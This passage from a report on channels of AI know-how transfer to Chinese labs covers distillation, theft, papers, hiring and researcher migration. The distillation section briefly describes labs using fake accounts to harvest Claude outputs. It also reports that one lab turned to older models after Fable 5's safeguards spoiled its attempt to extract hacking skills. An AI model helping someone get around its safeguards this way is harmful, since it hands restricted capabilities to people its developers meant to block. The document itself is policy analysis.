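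Few of the accused firms have answered in detail. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. He addressed the charge that distillation is improper in itself, but not the charge that labs used fake accounts. Beijing has warned of countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The case below covers DeepSeek's more specific denial about R1.

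#### How much it explains

The volume of data suggests that distillation matters mostly in the later stages of training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the total would be about 150 billion, less than half a percent of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max in 2025. At 10,000 tokens each, it would be about 4 percent. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, and Alibaba had nearly 190 times as many exchanges. Distillation could therefore supply most of the examples that teach a model how to reason and use tools, but only a small part of the text that gives it general knowledge.

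It is also fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot used data from Fable 5 within the 37 days between the two models' releases.

Researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes. Lambert thinks it probably accounts for a large part of the open models' ability to keep pace, but that it is becoming less relevant as labs rely more on reinforcement learning. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. McGuire gives it more weight in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, saying it lets companies recover a significant share, though never all, of an expensive training process at almost no cost. He also points out that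 Kimi K3 often introduces itself as Claude. A model can pick up such phrases from the web, which weakens that evidence, but he adds that Kimi K3's language closely resembles Fable 5's.

Lambert may underrate how much a stronger model can help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says Chinese labs used Claude to create practice tasks and judge answers, as well as to supply examples to copy. Alibaba also used it to help build training infrastructure and research new model architectures. That kind of help may matter more than distillation for limits on researchers, because a lab that can ask a strong model why its training run is failing has less need to hire someone who has seen the same failure before.

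The timing fits less well with the agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese labs' strategy. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign began in late 2024. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, shows the American lead on Epoch AI's index falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then growing to nine by November 2025. So most of the catching up came before the campaigns that officials describe, and the lead grew during them. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the lead might have grown faster without distillation.

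The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. At least eight of those, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

American labs can limit how much rivals learn from their models but probably can't stop it entirely. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable 5 because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, but then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

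### Theft of documents or weights

Stolen documents can include code, plans, and records of failed attempts that papers omit. Stolen weights would give a rival the finished model, even if its developer had never released it. Copying either could take hours or days, but a rival might need years to get access, and may never get it. Stolen plans are of limited use without people who can apply them, as the Soviet atomic bomb project showed.

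In the best-documented case in AI, US prosecutors charged Google engineer Linwei Ding in March 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files, mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The New York Times reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

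Neither case shows that theft helped a Chinese lab build a better model, and the accusations of 2026 are about the outputs of American models, not stolen weights. But successful spies leave little public evidence, so the amount that reaches China through theft could be close to nothing or quite large. Limits on whom American labs employ might have stopped someone in Ding's position, but they wouldn't stop a hacker working from abroad.

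### Seeing that something is possible

Every competitor can learn from a new product that its developers found a way to make it work, which saves time even if the developers explain nothing. Suppose a lab has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and each would take a month to test on its chips. Testing them in random order would take five and a half months on average to find the one that works. If a rival's product makes clear which idea works, the lab needs one month. The saving is greatest for labs that are short of chips, as Chinese labs are.

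OpenAI's o1 is probably the best example. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. It was OpenAI's first widely available model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, and it was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days later and released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME math problems, compared with 79.2 percent for the full version of o1.

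#### What DeepSeek could have learned from outside

OpenAI's announcement revealed its general approach. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and charts showed scores rising with both more training and more time to think. OpenAI also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, but users of the product saw only a summary.

Earlier papers offered hints, though not always good ones. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2023, described training a model to score each step of a solution, and the researchers released 800,000 human judgments of such steps. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on this kind of scoring, or on searching through a tree of possible solutions. DeepSeek reports that it tried both and could not make either work well enough.

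Distillation could have given DeepSeek answers from o1 and from older models such as GPT-4o. It would have been less useful for obtaining o1's reasoning, which OpenAI hid. The US agencies say DeepSeek had targeted reasoning abilities since 2024, but they don't say how much it obtained before it finished R1.

#### What DeepSeek says it worked out itself

DeepSeek's central method predates o1. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a score. Each attempt then gets a value of

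(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

and training makes attempts with high values more likely. If one attempt out of four is right, and the program gives it 1 and the others 0, the right attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. It only needs problems whose answers a program can check.

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3 without first giving it examples of reasoning to copy. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from solving 16 percent of the AIME problems to 71 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then used more reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. DeepSeek says it got some of those examples by prompting models for detailed answers, but doesn't name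 the models.

Nature published a revised version of the paper in September 2025. DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although V3's training data probably included some AI-written text from the web. Other researchers have since improved smaller models' reasoning with similar methods, which supports the claim that the last stage of training does not require outputs from an American model.

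*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes stopped to question its own reasoning before reinforcement learning began. So DeepSeek's method partly strengthened habits the model already had. Those habits may have come from human writing, from text written by American models, or from deliberate distillation, and the published work cannot show how much came from each.

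#### Why people could still have helped

Most of the researchers behind R1 had trained in China, but they could still have had help from people elsewhere. Lambert says it's accepted in Silicon Valley that people go home and chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. A DeepSeek researcher could have heard at a conference, or from a former classmate, that o1 did not use tree search. A tip like that might save weeks of work, and it would not show up in a paper.

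DeepSeek's failed attempts are weak evidence that it had no good source inside OpenAI, since such a source would have given it less reason to try methods that OpenAI had rejected. But the paper does not say when DeepSeek tried them or why it stopped. A Chinese lab with a strong model and relevant research of its own matched a major American advance within 130 days, but this case does not show whether it would have taken longer if its staff had never spoken to anyone abroad.

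### Independent invention

Two other Chinese labs followed o1 quickly, as DeepSeek did. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024. Moonshot published Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and, like R1, it used reinforcement learning without tree search or a model to score each step. Three Chinese labs probably would not have built reasoning models so quickly unless the idea had been within reach. But all three released their models after o1, so we can't tell from them how long the labs would have needed without OpenAI's example.

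The clearest evidence of Chinese labs' inventiveness is work they published first. Besides DeepSeek's designs, Chan cites an architecture from Moonshot that handles up to a million tokens of text with much less computation and memory. According to Luong, several advances by Chinese labs are now standard in the industry. These examples mostly concern efficiency, so they are weaker evidence of whether the same labs could find the next big advance as soon as an American lab with many more chips for experiments.

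Independent invention limits what any control can achieve, though it isn't strictly a channel, since no knowledge crosses a border. If a Chinese lab would have found a method itself within three months, keeping the method secret for a year delays the lab by at most three months. Developing the method itself also gives the lab experience that no other route supplies, because its researchers learn why the alternatives failed.

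### How the channels compare

No study has measured what share of Chinese labs' progress comes through each channel, and a simple split might not exist because the channels depend on one another. If a rival could learn a method from either a paper or a conversation, closing one of those routes would have no effect, but if it needed both, closing either could block it. DeepSeek may have needed o1's example to choose a direction and its own earlier research to get there, in which case its progress can't be divided between the two.

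The speeds below run from fastest to slowest. They are rough judgments from the cases above, and the place of theft is especially uncertain.

| Channel | How fast it works | What it cannot carry |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a product | The day of release | How to build it |
| Open weights | The day of release | Training data, the training recipe, and anything beyond the best open model |
| Distillation | Days to collect data, weeks to use it | How the developers trained the model, and models that outsiders can't query |
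| Papers | The day of publication, which may come six months or more after the discovery | Most failed attempts, and methods that labs keep secret |
| Theft | Hours or days to copy, but possibly years to gain access | The skill to use and adapt what the thief takes |
| Independent invention | Months to years | Little in principle, but it takes the most chips and time |

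## What know-how travels only with people, and how much does hiring it help a lagging lab?

Papers, open weights and stolen files leave out most of what a team learned while getting a method to work. Some of this know-how reaches another lab only through contact with people who have done the work. The best-known evidence comes from physics laboratories that tried to copy a laser.

### Copying a laser

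Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which ran on gas at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the technique reached seven British laboratories.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists about building TEA lasers and found that none had got one to work from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or a period of work there. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

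Secrecy explains some of this. Competing scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask missed a lot. But often the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021), Collins recalls that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a lab with a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

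Contact with other laboratories could also show that a difficulty was imaginary. One laboratory had received equations for the shape of the electrodes and thought it had to follow them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that not talking to each other wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

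Of the 12 transfers Collins mapped, only four involved a long stay at the other laboratory. Visits and phone calls were enough for the rest, so a ban on changing employers would have missed most of them. One British and one French laboratory also seem to have come close without help. They were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, though the simpler design had apparently not occurred to either.

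A lack of tacit knowledge can delay scientists by more than six months. In the summer of 1999, after some years of trying, Western scientists repeated measurements of sapphire's quality factor (how well a crystal keeps vibrating) that Russian scientists had made 20 years earlier. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the West.

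### What AI engineers learn by doing

AI labs can copy code exactly, which makes their methods easier to pass on than the methods for building a laser. But code doesn't show why researchers chose one setting over another, or what went wrong when they tried something else.

Labs rarely publish their failures, but in 2022 Meta released the logbook from training OPT-175B, a language model about as large as GPT-3. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times. At one point the team switched to a simpler optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of data), saw progress stall and switched back. An engineer who worked on that run would know to avoid the same change at another lab.

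Keeping a large training run stable is a skill of its own. When Google trained its PaLM model, also described in a 2022 paper, the model's error spiked on about 20 occasions. The engineers found that they could go back about 100 steps, skip 200 to 500 batches of data and carry on. The same batches caused no spikes when they were used at a different point in training, so the data alone was not at fault.

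Chinese labs now seem able to keep large training runs stable. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it never had to return to an earlier point in V3's training, and Moonshot reported in 2025 that it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no jumps in error. An American engineer could probably teach them less about stability today than in 2022. Experience with very large clusters may be an exception. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, while Meta used up to 16,000 for the largest Llama 3 model and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Chinese labs with few chips can't practise at that scale, though they have less use for the experience until they get more chips.

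How to prepare training data is another kind of know-how that takes many experiments to acquire. In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave an unusually full account of how it built FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Its researchers trained more than 70 small models to compare ways of choosing and cleaning the text. They expected removing duplicates across the whole collection to help, but it barely did. Removing them only within each crawl of the web worked better. Leading American labs publish much less about their data, so a recruit who remembers a few results like this could save a new employer weeks of tests.

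Experience also helps people choose what to try first. Yi Tay, who left Google to co-found the start-up Reka, wrote in a 2024 essay that the company lacked the resources to test every choice systematically. The team relied on instincts from earlier jobs and needed only a few short trial runs before training a good model with 21 billion parameters. But Tay's productivity at Google had also depended on its chips and code, which he could not take with him. The chips Reka rented were much less reliable, and the code available outside Google was worse.

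### What studies of hiring have measured

Economists and management researchers have tried to measure how much firms learn from the people they hire, mostly with patents. A patent lists its inventors and their employer and cites earlier patents, so researchers can see when an engineer changes firms and whether the new employer starts building on the engineer's old inventions.

Simply counting the ideas a firm uses after hiring would exaggerate the benefit of the hires. A firm moving into a new field will hire people from that field and use more of its ideas, some of which it would have used without the new staff. Firms also compete for people whose ideas are useful to everyone. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of who left IBM, lists the quality of an inventor's work among the factors that drove moves.

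Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, removed part of this bias. For inventors who changed firms, they paired earlier patents with similar ones, and found that the future employer cited the movers' patents more often even before hiring them. They therefore compared how much citations rose after the hire, instead of how many there were. Suppose a firm's citations of a recruit's patents rise from four a year to ten, while its citations of the matched patents rise from two to three. Comparing the increases attributes five extra citations a year to the hire, whereas comparing the final numbers would attribute seven.

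Singh and Agrawal found that hiring an inventor raised the firm's use of that person's earlier inventions by about 202 percent on average. The increase was from a very low base, with the rate going from 0.014 to 0.040 citations a year for each patent. The recruits themselves accounted for almost half the increase, while inventors at the firm who had not collaborated with them accounted for only about a third. The recruits' own role also stayed large for longer than Singh and Agrawal had expected. A lab that hires an engineer and later loses them may therefore keep only part of what it gained. Singh and Agrawal add that their method does not fully prove cause and effect, since firms choose whom to hire.

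Hiring has helped whole industries catch up with foreign leaders. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) followed 28 engineers who moved from American chip companies to Korea or Taiwan, and found that they kept building on their former employers' patents. According to the study, when Samsung entered the memory chip business in 1983, American and Japanese competitors predicted that it would need three years to produce a 64K chip, but its Silicon Valley laboratory mastered the design and production process in six months. Korean engineers from companies such as IBM and Intel were central to its work. In 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked abroad.

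But Samsung had also licensed the design from the American company Micron, received help from equipment makers and spent heavily on its own research. The competitors may also have been wrong about the three years. Experienced staff probably saved Samsung a lot of time, but not the whole two and a half years.

Samsung also had almost everything to learn. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), the same three researchers found that engineers who moved abroad passed on about as much knowledge as those who moved within the United States, and that firms learned more from recruits whose expertise was far from what the firm already knew. A Chinese lab that already trains models a few months behind the best should therefore gain less from each American-trained engineer than Samsung did in 1983.

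*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* ranks firms by how central they are in the flow of AI workers between employers. A one-standard-deviation rise in centrality was associated with a market value about 2.3 percent higher the next year, after controlling for the number of AI staff. That effect is small, and the paper doesn't measure whether the firms' AI models improved. Investors may reward a firm for hiring famous people before they have built anything.

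The same study found that attracting AI staff gave firms a less secure position than attracting other staff. On average, 73 percent of the most central U.S. firms in AI work kept that status from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent in other kinds of work. The data ends in 2022 and excludes China and all moves between regions, so it can't show what a Chinese lab gains from an American hire.

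### What happened when Meta and xAI hired from the leaders

A lagging lab in the United States can hire from the leaders almost freely. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and joined Meta in August. If know-how is the main thing such a lab lacks, it should be able to reach the frontier quickly by hiring.

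Meta tried to catch up by hiring in 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed users. In June it paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead Meta's AI work. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including some who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. The press reported offers of $100 million or more.

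It took more than a year for this to pay off. In February 2026, Meta's best released model was still about 19 months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Meta released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full in October 2026 and said it had caught up, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. The scores from Artificial Analysis give a mixed picture:

| Month in 2026 | Version of the index | Meta's model | Best model |
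|---|---|---|---|
| September | Old | Muse Spark 1.3: 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| October | Old | Muse Wonder Full: 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| November | New | Muse Wonder: 44 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |

The September scores come from a post reproduced in the newsletter The Code, and the October scores come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Muse Wonder Full scored higher than any model had in September, so by that measure Meta was at most about six weeks behind when Muse Wonder Full launched. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the much lower November score.

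The gap between Meta and the best model grew from two points in October to 21 in November, but Meta did not fall that far behind in a month. The November score is for Muse Wonder, the weaker of Meta's two models, Anthropic had released a new model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced several of the tests on October 27. Still, Meta looked further behind on the new tests. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full either scored no more than 50 or was not ranked. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, two points more than Muse Wonder, although Moonshot had far less money and could not recruit from American labs on anything like Meta's scale.

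xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started from nothing and reached the frontier in two years. Musk announced it in July 2023 with 11 co-founders, several of whom had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI or Google. In July 2025 its Grok 4 took first place on Artificial Analysis' index, and it was about a month behind on Epoch AI's. Meta had published its first Llama model in February 2023, and needed more than three and a half years from then to get as close with Muse Wonder Full. But xAI did not stay at the top. In October 2026, none of its models was among the six best on the new index.

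### How much was compute, money or management?

Both companies bought computing power as well as hiring people. xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months and then doubled it. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's post introducing its model, reports that the company trained the model at a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, after spending 14 months rebuilding its AI work from scratch. Meta credits the model's strength on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which depend heavily on computing power.

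Compute and money can't fully explain Meta's recovery, because Meta had plenty of both when it fell behind. The recruits brought know-how in 2025, but Meta also changed its leaders, its goals and the way its teams worked, so better management may have helped as much as anything the recruits had learned at OpenAI. xAI may have risen faster partly because it had no older organisation to rebuild.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from know-how with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning:

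ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

The period term captures methods that spread across the whole field, and the company term captures what one company does better than others with the same compute. Since b is about 0.79, a company effect of 0.79 has the same effect as using ten times the compute.

Across all the models, company effects explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences in performance. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent. Between Llama 2 in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, the best score rose from 30 to 85 percent, or by 2.5 on the equation's scale. More compute added 2.9, shared methods added 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added only 0.3. These gains add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 made relatively poor use of its compute.

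These figures probably understate know-how. The compute used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period. It takes experienced people to keep a run that large from failing, but the equation attributes the whole gain to compute. The study also counts a technique as shared even if it spread because engineers changed jobs. It excludes reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of the compute used for many proprietary models. Its results imply that OpenAI's methods were equivalent to having about ten times as much compute as a small developer, and DeepSeek's to having 2.3 times as much, but the margins of error are so wide that neither advantage is certain.

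Know-how made a much bigger difference for smaller models. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. This matters for Chinese labs, which have to get more out of fewer chips. Hiring an engineer who knows how to halve the compute a training run needs in effect doubles the computing power a lab has for that run.

### Do a few people carry most of it?

Offers of $100 million make sense only if a few researchers have much more valuable knowledge than their colleagues. Anthropic's early history partly supports this. A small group of former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021, and by March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus outscored GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic published, though getting there took three years and billions of dollars.

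OpenAI hardly suffered from their departure. It also lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in 2024, and it still has some of the strongest models. Enough of what those people knew remained with their colleagues and in the company's code and records. A few people can therefore know enough to help start a rival lab without being indispensable to the one they leave.

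Unlike a TEA laser, a frontier model is also too complex for any one person to know how to build all of it. Meta's paper on Llama 3 credits more than 500 people, and an expert in reinforcement learning may know little about preparing data or keeping a cluster running. A lagging lab would therefore probably need to hire a group of people with different skills, as Meta did, to acquire most of a leader's know-how. A single recruit could still help a lot if one problem they know how to solve is holding the lab back.

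Recruits don't always stay, either. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, a prominent 2025 hire, had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models. If AI labs resemble the firms in Singh and Agrawal's study, part of what he knows will leave with him.

### How fast does it go stale?

Methods in AI change quickly. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the methods shared across the field became 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. If that gain had been steady, efficiency would have doubled about every seven months, and someone who had been away for a year would know methods that needed over three times as much compute as the latest ones. But they estimate that the entire gain came before the middle of 2024, so know-how may become outdated in jumps rather than gradually. An engineer who left a lab just before it learned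 to train reasoning models would have missed the biggest change of that year.

Google DeepMind behaves as if its secrets stay valuable for about a year. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company used non-compete agreements of up to 12 months for some of its staff in Britain. It would have little reason to pay people not to work for that long if their knowledge were worthless after three months.

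The value of old knowledge also depends on how far behind the new employer is. Suppose an engineer leaves an American lab today for a Chinese lab that is five months behind. The Chinese lab would reach today's American level in five months anyway. If changing jobs and settling in take three months, the methods the engineer remembers will be ahead of the new lab's own for about two months. If the engineer also worked on a model that the American lab will release three months from now, the advantage lasts about five months. Meta, more than a year behind, could still learn from someone whose knowledge was a year old.

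This arithmetic applies to facts, such as which experiments failed or which mix of data worked best, but judgment lasts longer. Someone who has seen ten large training runs go wrong will probably find the fault in the eleventh more quickly, even if the methods are new. The patent evidence also suggests that recruits remain useful for years, although chip designs and other patented inventions may age more slowly than AI methods.

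A Chinese lab would therefore gain more from a steady flow of recruits than from hiring the same number at once. A control that stopped the flow would start to limit the lab's knowledge of the latest methods within months, but the lab would keep the judgment of everyone it had already hired.

### Can AI agents replace experience?

AI agents now write much of the code for AI research and can run experiments on their own. They can draw on the published record, including Meta's logbook and Google's advice on unstable training runs. A young engineer with a good agent can therefore get help with many problems that once required a veteran. Chinese labs have their own agents, which are only months behind the best American ones.

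But agents can't make up for a shortage of chips. An agent may write the code for ten experiments in a day, but the lab still has to wait for its cluster to run them. A person who knows which idea worked elsewhere saves the lab most of that time. Agents could therefore make this kind of knowledge more valuable to a Chinese lab, even as they reduce the value of ordinary programming skill. An agent might also learn to pick the right idea itself by studying the results of thousands of small experiments, and the labs with the most chips would be best placed to train such an agent.

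Language models may also turn tacit knowledge into written knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can identify the patterns behind experts' decisions and describe them as steps for novices to follow. The study isn't about AI research, but a lab could try the same with its own engineers. Agents also leave written logs of their experiments, including the failed ones. As more of a lab's experience is written down, a rival has less need to hire its staff and could gain more by stealing the files or questioning a model trained on them.

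## Who moves between American and Chinese AI labs?

Chinese researchers at American labs and universities are the people best placed to carry know-how from the United States to China, and most of them stay. Sheehan and Zhuang began with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the field's most selective conferences. Of these, 100 were at an American institution that year and had a first degree from China, a rough guide to where people come from. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

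### How firm the count is

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors and six are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. The ten returnees (people who trained or worked abroad and then went home) include two founders of start-ups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors.

Ten people are few to generalise from. If the 100 were a random sample of all such researchers, the true share of returnees could be between about 5 and 17 percent. Six years may also be too short to capture everyone who will return. According to Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, a website that tracks AI researchers by the year they finished their doctorates, the typical delay before a return is seven to ten years. Some of the 100 were still students in 2019, so a few more may yet go back.

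Broader data shows a similar pattern. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. For more recent graduates the figure is about 83 percent, so returning has become more common, but most still stay.

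### More researchers now start and stay in China

The bigger change is in how many researchers leave China in the first place. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, collected the 2019 data and repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2022. In 2019, 59 percent of authors worked at American institutions, and 27 percent of those had a first degree from China. By 2022 the American share had fallen to 42 percent, but 38 percent of that group had Chinese degrees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Researchers with Chinese degrees at American institutions therefore made up 16 percent of all authors in both years. The remaining 2022 figures come from Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*.

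| Share of all sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from China, working in the United States | 16% | 16% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

Chinese researchers in America therefore made up the same share of the field in both years, and almost all the growth in the Chinese share came from researchers working in China. The number of Chinese researchers in America probably rose, because NeurIPS accepted more papers in 2022. But the total number of top Chinese researchers grew much faster, so the share working in America fell from 56 percent to about 34 percent.

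The *China AI Atlas*, the best count from 2026, suggests that this has continued. It covers 10,969 researchers with links to China who published at NeurIPS or either of two similar conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among them, 164 finished their doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 in 2025. Of the 2025 graduates, 596 trained in China. Across all years, 79 percent of those with Chinese doctorates now work in China. The site is an early version, and the figures for recent graduates will change as these people settle somewhere.

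Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. These figures can't show how many people have stopped coming from China, because the company that supplied the data identifies talent outside China, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* explains. Fortune (2026) nevertheless suggested that China's progress might be part of the reason for the fall. The United States still has the largest net inflow of any country in the data.

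### Students, academics and lab staff

A student, a professor and an engineer from OpenAI each count as one returnee in these figures, though a Chinese lab would learn very different things from them.

Students are the largest group. About 880 of the *Atlas*'s 2025 group did not train in China or have no clear record of where they trained. If up to 17 percent of them go home within five years, in line with the figures for American doctorates, China gains at most about 150 AI researchers from that year's graduates, some of whom will have studied in Europe or Singapore. The estimate leaves out people who return after a master's degree, who are probably more numerous. Most students return with good general training and knowledge of their own research group's work. Few have seen how a frontier lab trains its best model, although an internship can show them some of the process.

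Fewer of the researchers who move are academics. The five professors among Sheehan and Zhuang's returnees amount to less than 1 percent of the original 100 per year. In one of the best-known cases, Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a well-funded new institute in Beijing, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that such academics carry tacit knowledge, for instance about which research questions are worth asking. That knowledge helps a country for decades, mainly through the students they teach, but it does little for a lab that needs to fix a training run quickly, since hardly any university has enough chips to train a frontier model.

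Staff who leave a frontier lab know the most about current methods, and they seem to be the smallest group of movers, though no public count exists. Over six years, four of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked joined or founded Chinese companies. If the leading American labs employed a hypothetical 2,000 Chinese researchers between them, the same rate would mean about 13 a year leaving for Chinese companies. The real number could easily be half or double that, and most would be too junior for anyone to report their moves.

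### Three senior moves

At least three senior researchers moved from Western AI companies to Chinese ones in 2025 and 2026, although the Australian Institute's essay also states that nobody has publicly reported a high-profile move of this kind.

The first was Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked at Google for about 17 years. Chinese media reported in February 2025 that Wu had joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lead basic research in Seed, its model team. ByteDance published a reasoning model, Seed1.5-Thinking, in April and released Doubao 1.6 in June, but it had already released Doubao 1.5 Pro in January, so its work on large models was well advanced before Wu could have changed much.

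Yao Shunyu, also known as Vinces Yao, left a researcher's post at OpenAI for a much bigger job at Tencent, the company behind WeChat. Yao had joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on AI agents (Yu, 2026). On December 17, 2025, Tencent announced that Yao, then 28, was its chief AI scientist and the head of two new departments, one for large language models and one for the computing systems behind them (Caixin Global, *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI*, 2026).

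According to *Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨)* on LabIndex, an online directory of AI researchers, Tencent began rebuilding its training software under Yao in February 2026 and had a new model, Hy3-Preview, in less than three months. The model has 295 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them at a time. Money, chips and better management may explain as much of Tencent's speed as know-how from OpenAI does, as with Meta's recovery. Tencent executive Dowson Tong praised Yao for simplifying things at the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*.

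The second OpenAI hire was Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google DeepMind and then alongside Yao at OpenAI. Tian joined Tencent in July 2026 and by September was head of its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). Tian reports to Yao. Hy3-Preview was ready before Tian arrived, so Tian's work at Tencent did not contribute to it. But the hire suggests that one recruit can attract former colleagues.

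What these people learned can also spread between Chinese companies. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in the past year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). They included experts in training infrastructure and computer vision. The article's Chinese source, Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), adds that a few others joined Alibaba's model team and strengthened its reinforcement learning. A method that Wu brought from Google could therefore have reached Tencent and Alibaba without either company hiring anyone from Google.

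### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

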